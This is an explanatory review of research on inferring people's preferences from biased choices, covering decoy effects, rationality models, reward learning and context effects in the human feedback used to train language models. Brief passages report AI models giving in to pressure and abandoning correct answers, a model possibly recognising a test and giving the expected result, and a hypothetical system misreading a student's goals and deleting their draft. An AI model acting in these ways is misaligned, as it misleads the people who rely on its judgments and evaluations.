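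Biased behaviour can be more informative than rational behaviour because it sometimes varies with what the person wants when rational behaviour does not. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned far ahead merged between two other cars whether or not they cared much about speed. Drivers who planned only a few steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared a lot about speed, and merged otherwise. An observer who knew that a driver was short-sighted could therefore use the manoeuvre to infer how much the driver cared about speed. The observer's uncertainty fell by about as much as it would if four possible rewards were narrowed to two when drivers were the most short-sighted, and hardly at all when they were the most far-sighted.

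Random error can help in the same way. A person who always takes the better option will choose an apple over a cake every time, whether they like it slightly more or much more. But if they follow the Luce model and take the apple 73% of the time, we can infer that its utility is 1 higher than the cake's.

The same may be true of decoys, although *Human irrationality* did not test them. Farmer and colleagues found that decoys swayed people mainly when the two main options were close in value. If a decoy changes someone's choice, they probably value the two options almost equally. An observer who knows this can learn more from the switch than from a choice that never changes.

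All of this depends on the robot knowing the person's bias. When it assumed instead that a biased person was rational apart from random error, it often did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because they can't see a larger one further off. The robot then wrongly concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much to them.

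Even an imperfect model of the person's bias could help the robot. In many cases, the robot did better by assuming the right kind of bias, even to the wrong degree, than by assuming random error. It also did better when it mistook one form of short-sightedness for another. These results are encouraging, but they come only from simulated people, each with a single bias. Chan, Critch and Dragan also raise the idea of training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, so that robots can learn more from them.

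### Fitting the rationality parameter

A simpler remedy is to keep the Luce model and adjust $\beta$. Researchers often fix it at 1 or another value. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) instead estimates it from a calibration stage, in which a person gives feedback on a reward the robot already knows.

They found that overestimating $\beta$ does more harm than underestimating it. When two options differ in true reward by 1, the probability that a person picks the worse one is 27% if $\beta$ is 1, but about 1 in 22,000 if $\beta$ is 10. A robot that assumes the higher value will therefore practically rule out the true reward after one such mistake. If it assumes too low a value, it stays uncertain for longer, but the true reward still fits the choices of a person who never makes mistakes as well as any other reward does.

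Ghosal and colleagues also tried this on simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting $\beta$ helped when people were short-sighted or paid attention only to the most intense moment of an experience, but not when they were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. The fitted robot often did much worse than one that knew the true bias. In a study with seven real people, fitting $\beta$ helped with demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult by making the controls prone to slip, but made little difference to comparisons, which people found easy.

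No value of $\beta$ can fix the decoy example, because $\beta$ represents how often people make mistakes and a decoy changes which mistakes they make. With enough choices from the larger menu, the inferred gap settles at $0.32/\beta$, which always favours the target. Lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.5 doubles the gap to 0.64.

### Inferring utilities through a model of comparison

In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities*, De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues replaced the Luce model with the noisy-comparison model of Howes and colleagues. An observer who assumes this model can explain why people choose the target 55% of the time, the competitor 40% and the decoy 5% without giving the target a higher value than the competitor, because comparison with the decoy accounts for the difference.

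Inferring a person's values this way is hard to compute. Howes and colleagues knew how the values of their gambles were generated, but here the system has to infer what the person values. It also cannot observe the person's noisy estimates, so for every candidate set of values it has to average over all the estimates and comparisons the person might have had. Computing this average directly would take far too long, so De Peuter and colleagues trained one neural network to predict the expected values a person would form from given observations, and a second to predict the resulting choices. The first network ranked gambles in the same order as the original method in 92% of cases.

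De Peuter and colleagues tested their model on four sets of human choices. They compared it with other models, including one by Kiran Tomlinson and Austin Benson in which the weight of each attribute shifts with the average attributes of the menu. They also built a version of their own model that includes this shift. The table shows how badly each model predicted choices it had not seen, so lower numbers are better.

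| Choices | Luce model | Shifting weights | Noisy comparison | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, three at a time | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Voting districts, two at a time | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Cars, six at a time | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| Rental properties, three at a time | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

The combined model predicted best, or tied for best, in three of the four data sets. On the car data it predicted less well than the model with shifting weights, perhaps because there were too few different menus to train the networks well. The improvements over the Luce model were between 1% and 7%.

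The gain in inferring values was much larger. People in the district study had judged which of two voting districts was more compact, and separate small groups had ranked six larger sets of districts. De Peuter and colleagues inferred values from the pairwise judgments and checked them against the rankings, using a score of 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The Luce model scored 0.16, the shifting-weights model 0.29 and the noisy-comparison model 0.62. These scores mean that the Luce model ordered about 58% of pairs as the rankings did, and the noisy-comparison model about 81%.

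The model with shifting weights predicted the district choices better than the noisy-comparison model, but its inferred values agreed much less with the rankings. A model can therefore predict people's choices well without accurately inferring what they value. The districts also came in pairs, so there was no decoy to correct for. The improvement must come from how the model represents a comparison of two options, which suggests that the Luce model can mislead even without a third option.

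The result needs some caution because the values matched the rankings only after the researchers constrained the models, and they constrained their own models using their knowledge of which settings were plausible. They also report a significance level below 0.001 for a test across the six sets of rankings. Six pairs of numbers cannot produce a level that low in such a test, so it presumably also counted repeated runs of the same inference.

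In another test, a system chose which questions to learn from, selecting the 25 most informative menus from the records of each of 75 people in the rental study. The noisy-comparison model predicted the remaining choices better than its rivals at every step after the first. It has context effects built in, while the model with shifting weights needs far more choices to learn them. In simulations of people designing car frames and drainage networks, the system made good recommendations after about ten questions. The simulated designers chose exactly as the model assumes, so real designers would probably need more questions.

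### Models that only predict context effects

Other researchers let a neural network learn context effects from data without saying what causes them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, give each option $j$ on a menu $S$ a utility that depends on everything else there:

$$u_j(S) = v_j(\varnothing) + \sum_{k} v_j(\{k\}) + \sum_{k,l} v_j(\{k,l\}) + \dots$$

The first term is the option's value by itself. The next terms are the effects of each other option, then of each pair of other options, and so on. An attraction effect appears as a positive $v_j(\{k\})$, where $k$ is the decoy and $j$ the target. A compromise effect needs a term for a pair, because an option is in the middle only if it has another option on each side. Each layer of the network adds effects of a higher order, so a designer can limit the order by choosing the number of layers.

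The model predicted Londoners' travel choices better than the Luce model did, with an error on new data of 0.643 compared with 0.864. It also did better on hotel bookings. For shopping trips around San Francisco, a version limited to the effects of single options and pairs fitted the data almost as well as one that included effects of every order.

But the utilities in such a model need not correspond to anything a person wants. One example in *DeepHalo* uses invented market shares for soft drinks. Coke and 7-Up sell equally well when they are the only two drinks. When Pepsi joins them, Coke's share falls to 1% and 7-Up stays at 50%, because people who want a cola nearly always take Pepsi. The model represents this as a fall of 3.9 in Coke's utility relative to 7-Up's. The cola drinkers still like Coke as much as before but prefer Pepsi, so a machine fetching drinks for them should still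 bring Coke when the Pepsi runs out.

Choices also don't determine the size of each effect. In the decoy example, the decoy may have made the target seem better by 0.32, made the competitor seem worse by 0.32, or raised both but the target by 0.32 more. The shares are the same in each case because only differences in utility affect the choice. Zhang and colleagues point out that a modeller can identify relative effects from the data, but needs further constraints to identify the separate terms.

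Taking $v_j(\varnothing)$ as what the person really wants, and the rest as distortion, works for the decoy but not for the diner who ordered steak after hearing about the frog legs. He had learned something true about the cook from the longer menu. A model fitted to his orders would record a positive effect of frog legs on steak, exactly as it records the effect of a decoy on its target.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the matter

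Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a result about a general version of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner is a rule that turns any reward into behaviour, and it includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$, and wants to recover $R$.

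In the first part of the proof, we pair any reward with a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward is. This pair fits the behaviour perfectly in every possible situation, so more observation doesn't help.

The person who takes the apple from one menu and the ordinary cake from another could be any of the following.

| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| Healthy food | Overrates a cake that is healthier than its neighbour |
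| Healthy food, with extra satisfaction from beating a neighbouring cake | Always takes what they want most |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed rule for each menu |
| To take exactly the items they take | Always takes what they want most |
| To avoid exactly the items they take | Always takes what they want least |

Preferring simpler explanations, a common way to dismiss contrived ones in science, does not rule out the last three rows, even though most people would call them contrived. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's main result. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. For the last three rows, this program is little longer than a description of the behaviour itself, so these explanations are among the shortest possible. A realistic explanation also has to say how strong each bias is and when it occurs. Armstrong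 and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that this makes it longer.

We provably cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite by choosing the simpler explanation. If we reverse the reward in any explanation of a person's behaviour, and have the planner reverse it back before using it, the behaviour is the same and the program is only slightly longer. The hypothesis that a person wants to be healthy and eats sensibly is therefore hardly simpler than the hypothesis that they want to be ill and get every decision backwards.

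People often guess each other's wishes correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they make mistakes, and that a machine would need such assumptions too. De Peuter and colleagues assume that a person's values are the same on every menu and that the person's choices are the best possible given noise. These assumptions may be good, but they don't follow from the choices.

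### Learning the bias and the goal together

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, looked for the weakest assumptions that would still let a system infer what a person wants. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. A system that assumes the student gives too much weight to immediate pleasures might infer that they enjoy writing through the night. It might then delete the draft so that they can enjoy writing it again.

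The researchers trained a neural network to imitate a demonstrator's planning while also inferring what the demonstrator wanted. The 12 simulated demonstrators moved around small grids, and some were optimal while others were short-sighted, overconfident or noisy. The researchers assumed throughout that each demonstrator planned the same way on every grid. The table shows how much of the available reward a planner could collect by pursuing the inferred goals, averaged over all the demonstrators.

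| Assumption about the demonstrator | Share of the available reward |
|---|---|
| Unknown planner, with known goals in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks | 89.5% |
| Unknown planner, assumed to be close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Rational apart from random error | 79.7% |
| Optimal | 67.0% |
| Unknown planner, with no further assumption | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. As with the voting districts, the network was worse at inferring what the demonstrator wanted than the version that assumed near-optimal planning, even though it was better at predicting behaviour. It predicted the optimal demonstrator's moves on new grids with 72% accuracy, compared with 64% for the other version.

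Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning the demonstrator's bias is outweighed by the loss in accuracy from planning with a neural network instead of an exact algorithm. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planner that assumed optimality recovered goals worth 98% of the reward, while the learned planners managed between 87% and 89%. The averages over all 12 demonstrators are more favorable to their method, because the exact planner got only 72% after failing almost completely with some of the noisy ones. They did not test an exact planner that allowed for noise, which would have been the fairest comparison.

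### Evidence that could break the tie

Besides assuming that people are nearly rational, an observer could look at how they reach a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand that only one very unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob is playing as if he has it. Alice calls. She might be calling because she wants to win money and judges Bob's hand by the odds, or because she loves Bob, wants him to win, and judges his hand by his confidence. Her call fits both explanations, but if we could see that her reasoning used the cards and ignored Bob's manner, we would know that she wanted the money. Seeing this in a person requires knowing what their brain activity represents, which is itself a hard problem.

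Some decisions also reveal more about a person's preferences than others. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies yes-or-no decisions made under uncertainty, where the aim is to infer how bad the person considers one kind of mistake compared with the other. Suppose a doctor treats patients for an infection whenever its probability is above 20%. If the doctor decides optimally, missing a case must be four times as bad as treating someone needlessly. Decisions about patients who are obviously ill or obviously well would not reveal this ratio. The paper proves that preferences are easier to identify when decisions are more uncertain, and that uncertain decisions can reveal them exactly even if the person decides suboptimally. These results are compatible with the impossibility proof because so much of the problem is fixed in advance.

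The most practical way to correct for decoys may be to measure the bias where the right answer is known, as in the calibration stage of Ghosal and colleagues. In the petrol task of Gaudeul and Crosetto, two offers with the same price per litre are worth the same, so any preference for the target must come from the decoy. If the decoy shifts a person's log odds towards the target by 0.32 in this task, the system can subtract 0.32 from the gap it infers in other choices with a similar decoy. In the opening example, this would give the correct gap of zero.

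This requires the decoy to have the same effect in both settings, much as Shah and colleagues assumed that their demonstrators planned the same way on every grid. Frederick and colleagues found the attraction effect when options were described by numbers but not when people could taste the drinks they were choosing between, which gives reason to doubt that the effect is the same. If the system corrected choices among drinks by an amount it had measured with petrol prices, it would wrongly infer that the person prefers the competitor.

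## Context effects in the feedback that trains language models

Reward inference also plays a large part in training language models, where researchers call it reinforcement learning from human feedback. The usual procedure has four steps.

1. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. A person, the annotator, reads both and picks the better one.
3. Researchers train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score, to predict these choices.
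4. They train the language model to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

The reward model usually relies on the two-option Luce model, which *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), an overview of the field, describes as heavily used for this purpose. For a reward model $r$, training minimises the average of

$$-\ln \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(\text{chosen})-r(\text{rejected}))}}$$

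The reward model scores an answer using only the prompt and the answer, so it cannot account for which answer was on the left, how the instructions were worded or what the annotator thought the comparison was for. If any of these affected the annotator's choice, the reward model can only learn the effect as if it came from the answers themselves. If annotators tend to pick the left-hand answer, showing the answers in random order removes most of the harm, because every answer benefits equally often. Randomising which answers appear together is harder, because a language model writes some kinds of answer much more often than others.

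### Annotators who contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two public collections of ratings. In one, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts asked for the same thing in different words. When the same person rated both prompts in a pair, the ratings differed by 15 points or less in 70.8% of cases and by more than 30 points in 16.7%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

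In the other collection, PRISM, some annotators rated an identical exchange more than once. One annotator rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello", an offer of help, three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. The wording was the same each time, so the inconsistency was not a framing effect. Such inconsistency need not harm a reward model if the errors average out.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that the more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Some of the link between consistency and harm ratings may come from the scale, since a person who rates nearly everything at 95 has little room to contradict themselves. The paper leaves open whether removing the inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

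People contradict themselves more when the answers they compare are close in quality. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of answers and then judged the same pairs again three days later. They chose the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it only slightly better. Decoys also swayed Farmer's participants mainly when two gambles were close in value, so context probably has the most influence on the least stable comparisons.

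### Swapped choices and wrong labels

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare pairs of AI answers and explain their choices. In four trials per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants noticed the swap in only 9% of these 200 trials. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, was then shown the other answer, and praised it as "specific and accurate", although it stated that Lucifer was a planet.

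The experiment shows that annotators would rarely notice a software error that mixed up their answers, and that asking them to justify a choice is a poor way to check it. It does not show that their original choices were arbitrary, and ordinary annotation records those choices unchanged as labels.

Wu also measured what wrong labels do to a reward model by flipping a random share of the labels in a standard data set. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers halved when 16% of labels were wrong for a small reward model, and when 33% were wrong for a larger one. A simple calculation gives a figure in between. If someone flips a share $c$ of the labels, an answer that people prefer with probability $p$ wins with probability

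$$\tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2c)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

so a small lead halves at $c = 25\%$. But the lead doesn't change sign until half the labels are wrong, which helps to explain why flipping 10% of them lowered the reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

To test the effect on outputs, Wu had another model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model selected the answer it scored highest from samples of up to 64, and a reward model trained on the unaltered labels scored the selected answers. The gain from larger samples shrank as more labels were wrong, and vanished at 50%. Labels that are wrong half the time contain no information, so no training method could have done better with them. More worryingly, the reward model trained on those labels still gave its own selections higher scores as the samples grew, so a developer watching only those scores would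 have thought the selection was working.

Context matters most when the two options in a pair have similar scores, so its effects would not flip labels at random. When Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps in score, the reward signal almost disappeared, whereas flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Flipping all of the closest pairs is a worst case, because context would change only some of those choices.

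### Beliefs about what the agent can do

In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) argue that annotators' preferences depend on how capable they believe the agent to be. Suppose an annotator compares two routes for a self-driving car, a short one along the edge of a cliff and a long one well away from it. The short route is better for a car that drives perfectly, but a car that sometimes swerves should take the long one.

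In a simplified version, a safe action earns 0, while a risky one leads to a position from which the agent either wins 10 or loses 10. If the agent wins with probability $q$, the risky action is worth $20q - 10$. An annotator who expects $q$ to be 0.9 values the risky action at 8 and prefers it. But if the trained agent wins only 30% of the time, the risky action is worth −4.

In a study with human participants, Dandekar and colleagues changed people's beliefs about an agent's abilities and found a statistically significant change in their preferences. The options were the same, so this is a context effect, but a sensible one. Giving such comparisons less weight would discard good judgments, so it would be better to tell annotators what the agent will be able to do. In simulations, the trained agent usually performed best when annotators' beliefs were close to what it could achieve, and it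 often performed worse when they assumed it would perform perfectly.

### Training that assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives

The same answer can be written in many ways, so language has many options that, like red and blue buses, are nearly the same. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "cat" and "feline" as guesses at someone's favourite pet.

If the reward model assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), near-duplicate answers can make training favour the kind of answer that fewer people prefer. Suppose 60% of people want a detailed answer, 40% want a short one, and nobody cares which detailed answer they get. Annotators see two detailed answers and one short one. The detailed answers get 30% of choices each and the short one gets 40%, so the reward model scores the short answer higher by $\ln(0.4/0.3) \approx 0.29$. The language model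 then learns to write short answers. If annotators had seen one answer of each kind, the detailed one would have scored higher.

The problem gets worse when the language model already writes mostly popular answers, since these then compete with one another. Let $\zeta$ be the share of its answers that are of the popular kind, and $n$ the number of answers each annotator sees. Xu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, training favours the less popular kind whenever the popular kind's share of supporters is below

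$$F = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^n}{1 - \zeta^n - (1-\zeta)^n}$$

The table shows this threshold when the model writes the popular kind 80% of the time.

| Answers shown together | Support the popular kind needs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 66% |
| 10 | 78% |

Xu and colleagues also tested the problem on real text. They collected answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" and used GPT-4 to simulate annotators who chose the more informative GPT-4 answers about 70% of the time. When each comparison had one answer from each model, the reward model predicted about 70% of new choices correctly. When each comparison had one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, accuracy fell below 50% and the reward model tended to score GPT-3.5 higher. The test used a single prompt, but the result is consistent with the theory, because the three GPT-4 answers split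 70% of choices, or about 23% each, while the GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%.

The paper suggests turning a choice among four answers into several paired comparisons. This helps only if annotators see the answers in pairs. Counting the chosen answer as the winner against each of the other three doesn't fix the problem. In 100 choices among one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, annotators choose the GPT-3.5 answer 30 times, which counts as 90 wins over GPT-4 answers. They choose a GPT-4 answer 70 times, but each of those choices counts as only one win over GPT-3.5, for a total of 70. The reward model therefore still scores the GPT-3.5 answer higher.

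Most developers do use pairs, which avoids this error. But some methods that train the language model directly to reflect the variety of people's preferences fail even with pairs. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea that the model can word in 10 ways, and 40% prefer an idea it can word in 100 ways. A method called inclusive learning makes each wording of the popular idea 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the other. The model then expresses the popular idea only $15/115$, or 13%, of the time. Long answers have more possible wordings than short ones, so such a method would tend to make answers longer.

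### Decoys in paired comparisons

Having people compare answers in pairs doesn't completely remove the influence of irrelevant answers. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) explain in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that the standard reward model ranks answers by their average win rate against all the others in the data. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers B, R, G from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them R, G, B. R ranks first because its average win rate is 70%, compared with 60% for B. If G were removed, B would rank first, because 60% of people prefer it to R.

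| Answer | Wins against B | Wins against R | Wins against G | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| R | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| G | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

If the data contain only B and R, the reward model ranks B first. Adding G, which everyone considers worse than R, makes the model rank R first. G acts as a decoy for R, so the reward model shows an attraction effect even though none of the annotators does.

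*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) produced a reversal like this in simulation. With two options, the trained model almost always chose the majority's favourite, but after a third was added to the data, it almost always chose the other original option. The paper proposes a voting rule, the maximal lottery, that picks the option that would beat every alternative in a majority vote, if one exists, and otherwise chooses at random with suitable probabilities. This rule chose the majority's favourite in both cases.

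Procaccia and colleagues propose the smaller change of giving less weight to answers that have near-copies in the data. In a test with answers and comparisons generated by language models, adding near-copies changed the standard reward model much more than the weighted one. Their guarantee applies to near-copies that annotators value almost equally, so it does not cover a decoy that everyone ranks below the answer it resembles.

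Some newer training methods still rely on IIA. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) learns from the data how a difference in reward translates into choices, but it still gives each answer a single reward. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) trains on choices among more than two answers. One version uses the Luce model, so that version is subject to the error that Xu and colleagues described.

### Giving suspect comparisons less weight

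Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, keep the Luce model but let its rationality parameter $\beta$ vary from one comparison to the next. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability $D$ that a bias influenced the annotator's choice. The comparison then gets

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the level of suspicion at which $\beta$ falls to one half and $k$ sets how sharply it falls. A low $\beta$ reduces the influence of that choice on the reward model.

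One test used multiple-choice questions designed to trigger 29 biases. Each question had an unbiased answer and a biased one, and simulated annotators usually picked the biased one. The untrained language model answered 42.4% of new questions correctly.

| Biased to unbiased choices | Correct after training with fixed $\beta$ | Correct after training with adjusted $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
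| 3 to 1 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 to 1 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The improvement is large, but nearly all of it comes from the judge. When annotators choose the biased and unbiased answers equally often, their choices don't indicate which is correct, but the judge could pick out the biased answer 82.2% of the time. If three in four annotators choose the biased answer, the reward model prefers the correct one only when the judge gives each correct choice more than three times as much weight as a biased one.

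Horter and colleagues also had to correct the judge's scores. They used 20 questions with known answers for each bias to find which biases had reversed scores, and flipped those scores. For the 21 biases that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, adjusting $\beta$ raised accuracy by over 80 percentage points. For four biases that it detected little better than chance, the gain was at most one point.

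### Who decides which comparisons are biased

In this experiment, the researchers chose questions with known answers, treated those answers as the standard, and used some of them to set $\theta$ and $k$. They acknowledge a risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret people's choices only where long-running psychological experiments have found people to be less rational.

That defence works for puzzles about probability, but annotators also judge whether advice is kind or a request is harmful, and those questions have no answer key. A judge could mistake a reasonable response to context for a bias, as when a patient infers from "85% survive" that the usual treatment is worse. Cleaning the data can also change the standard the model learns. Removing the inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, for example, would make the ratings of harm harsher. The harsher standard may be right, but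 the removed annotators' inconsistency isn't enough to show that.

Using a language model as the judge adds problems. Wu told fifteen models that they had chosen the opposite of their actual choice. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. When Wu stated their choice correctly but pressed them to change it, the median model gave in about 91% of the time.

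Measuring the context effect is less intrusive than asking a judge to recognise it. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small share of the comparisons with the wording or order changed. This does not require anyone to decide which answer is right, though someone still has to decide that the changes should not matter.

### Option lists and an AI decision model

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, ran a preregistered test on Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option on a list. They made 299,463 calls to Jev, mostly to sort texts such as bank customers' questions into categories. For each text, they listed the correct category and the strongest wrong one, then added a third. They measured how the odds between the first two changed on texts where both had a real chance.

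Every kind of added option changed the odds more than repeating an identical call did. Even an off-topic category that received at most 0.1% of the probability typically changed them by a factor of about 1.2. A paraphrase of the wrong category changed them by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7.

| | Correct category | Wrong category | Paraphrase of the wrong category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adding the paraphrase | 66% | 34% | – |
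| After | 64% | 24% | 12% |
| Luce model's prediction | 49% | 26% | 26% |

Jev therefore handles red and blue buses much better than the Luce model would, although it still gives the paraphrase less than an equal share. A category similar to the wrong one also took probability from it, which is a similarity effect. Rajput and colleagues conclude that there was no attraction effect, but their test did not include a decoy like those in Huber's beer experiment, because a similar category is not a plainly worse version of the wrong one.

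Longer lists changed the odds more. When the researchers added off-topic categories to bring the total to 255, the odds changed by a factor of almost 2.8. A company that acts only when Jev's probability exceeds 80% therefore applies a different standard whenever it changes the list.

Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each category almost eliminated the effect. But choosing the category with the highest probability of "yes" was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than asking Jev to choose from the list. With 128 categories, accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. Another model, which scored each category separately, did slightly better than Jev on lists of two categories and worse on lists of 255. These results fit the argument that comparing options can improve choices, although the two models differ in other ways.

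### Decoys and frames in language models

There are fewer tests of true decoys. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) gave attraction and compromise menus to people and language models that imitated them. The people showed an attraction effect but no compromise effect, while the models showed a reversed compromise effect. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) reports a pattern like the attraction effect when a language model chooses routes. A new toll road that is slower and more expensive than an existing one gets few drivers but makes the existing toll road more popular.

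Models' shopping decisions depend on presentation too. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) had models choose among three products. GPT-5 was 31 percentage points less likely to choose a product when it was listed first. A nudge towards a product made GPT-5 9.5 points more likely to choose it, and Claude Sonnet 4 25 points more likely. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), models were on average more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure rather than practicality. Part of that response is reasonable, since a customer who mentions a special treat has said something about what they want.

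Framing effects vary widely between models. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison of 20 models in which the wording of gains and losses affected conversational models but not those trained to reason at length. Jev's probabilities can move in the opposite direction from people's choices. For the edited problem in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, describing the outcomes as losses lowered the probability Jev gave the risky option by an average of 10.7 points.

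### A model that misreads the menu

When an assistant makes inconsistent recommendations, its preferences may be inconsistent or it may have misunderstood the options. In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) propose a way to tell which. Their assistant has a fixed ranking of all options, but it replaces the menu $S$ with its own interpretation $I(S)$, which can leave out options or include ones that aren't in $S$. It then picks the highest-ranked option in $I(S)$. The only restriction is that if $T$ contains everything in $S$, then $I(T)$ contains everything in $I(S)$.

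To test whether the assistant's choices fit the model, we record that it prefers $x$ to $y$ whenever it picks $x$ from a menu and $y$ from a smaller menu inside it. Kops and Tsakas prove that the choices fit the model if and only if these recorded preferences never form a cycle.

Suppose an assistant picks an apple over an ordinary cake, but picks the ordinary cake when a sweeter cake is also available. Suppose it also picks correctly when there is only one item. The first menu contains the menu with only the ordinary cake, so choosing the apple from it implies that the assistant prefers the apple to that cake. The second menu contains the menu with only the apple, so choosing the ordinary cake from it implies the opposite preference. The model cannot explain this cycle. Misreading can account for such a switch only if the assistant misreads even a menu with a single item, which is easy to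 check.

An assistant that passes the test may still not share its user's preferences. Several rankings can fit the same recommendations, so the two may agree on every menu but rank the options differently. The ranking can be identified under a stricter condition, which also requires that $I(T)$ contain everything in $I(S)$ only if $T$ contains everything in $S$. Even then, the assistant may recommend something that isn't on the menu.

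### Text, feedback or limited computation

A language model could acquire context effects from the human writing it learns to predict, from annotators' choices, or from its own limits in working out which option is best.

Language models can show context effects without being trained on feedback. Rajput and colleagues also tested a base model, trained only to predict text, and a single added option typically changed its odds by a factor of two to three. Reward models can also pick up human habits from text. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) trained reward models to prefer answers that follow instructions, but the reward models often preferred answers resembling ordinary internet text. For example, when a prompt included an instruction not to answer in capitals but mentioned a $100 payment for doing so, the reward models often failed to prefer the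 answer that followed the instruction.

A model can also learn about a bias from its training text without normally showing it. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), gpt-oss-120B almost always chose the certain option in both versions of a framing problem. When the prompt named the framing effect, the model chose the certain option 99% of the time in the gain frame and 38% in the loss frame. The difference was even larger for invented scenarios, so the model was not just recalling the published figures. It may have been imitating people, or recognised a test and given the expected result.

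Feedback can nevertheless create biases. The accuracy of Horter and colleagues' language model fell from 42.4% to 1.8% after training on simulated choices that were biased three times out of four. Real annotators may be much less biased. *CogBias* (2026) mentions earlier findings that models trained to follow instructions are sometimes more sensitive to framing. But such training often uses written examples instead of comparisons, so it is unclear how much annotators' context effects contribute to this sensitivity.

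The evidence for limited computation comes mostly from close choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) offered models pairs of gambles and then swapped their positions. Position decided none of the choices when one gamble was clearly better, 14% when the gambles involved a trade-off between risk and return, and 42% when they were about equally attractive. This is consistent with position mattering only when a model has little other basis for choosing, but a habit learned from text could have the same effect.

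The absence of framing effects in reasoning models also suggests that more computation helps, but these models are trained differently from conversational ones. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) sets out a more direct comparison, between agents with reasoning turned off and agents with it set high. It hypothesizes that reasoning will make agents less susceptible to nudges that work automatically on people, but more susceptible to those that work by prompting reflection.
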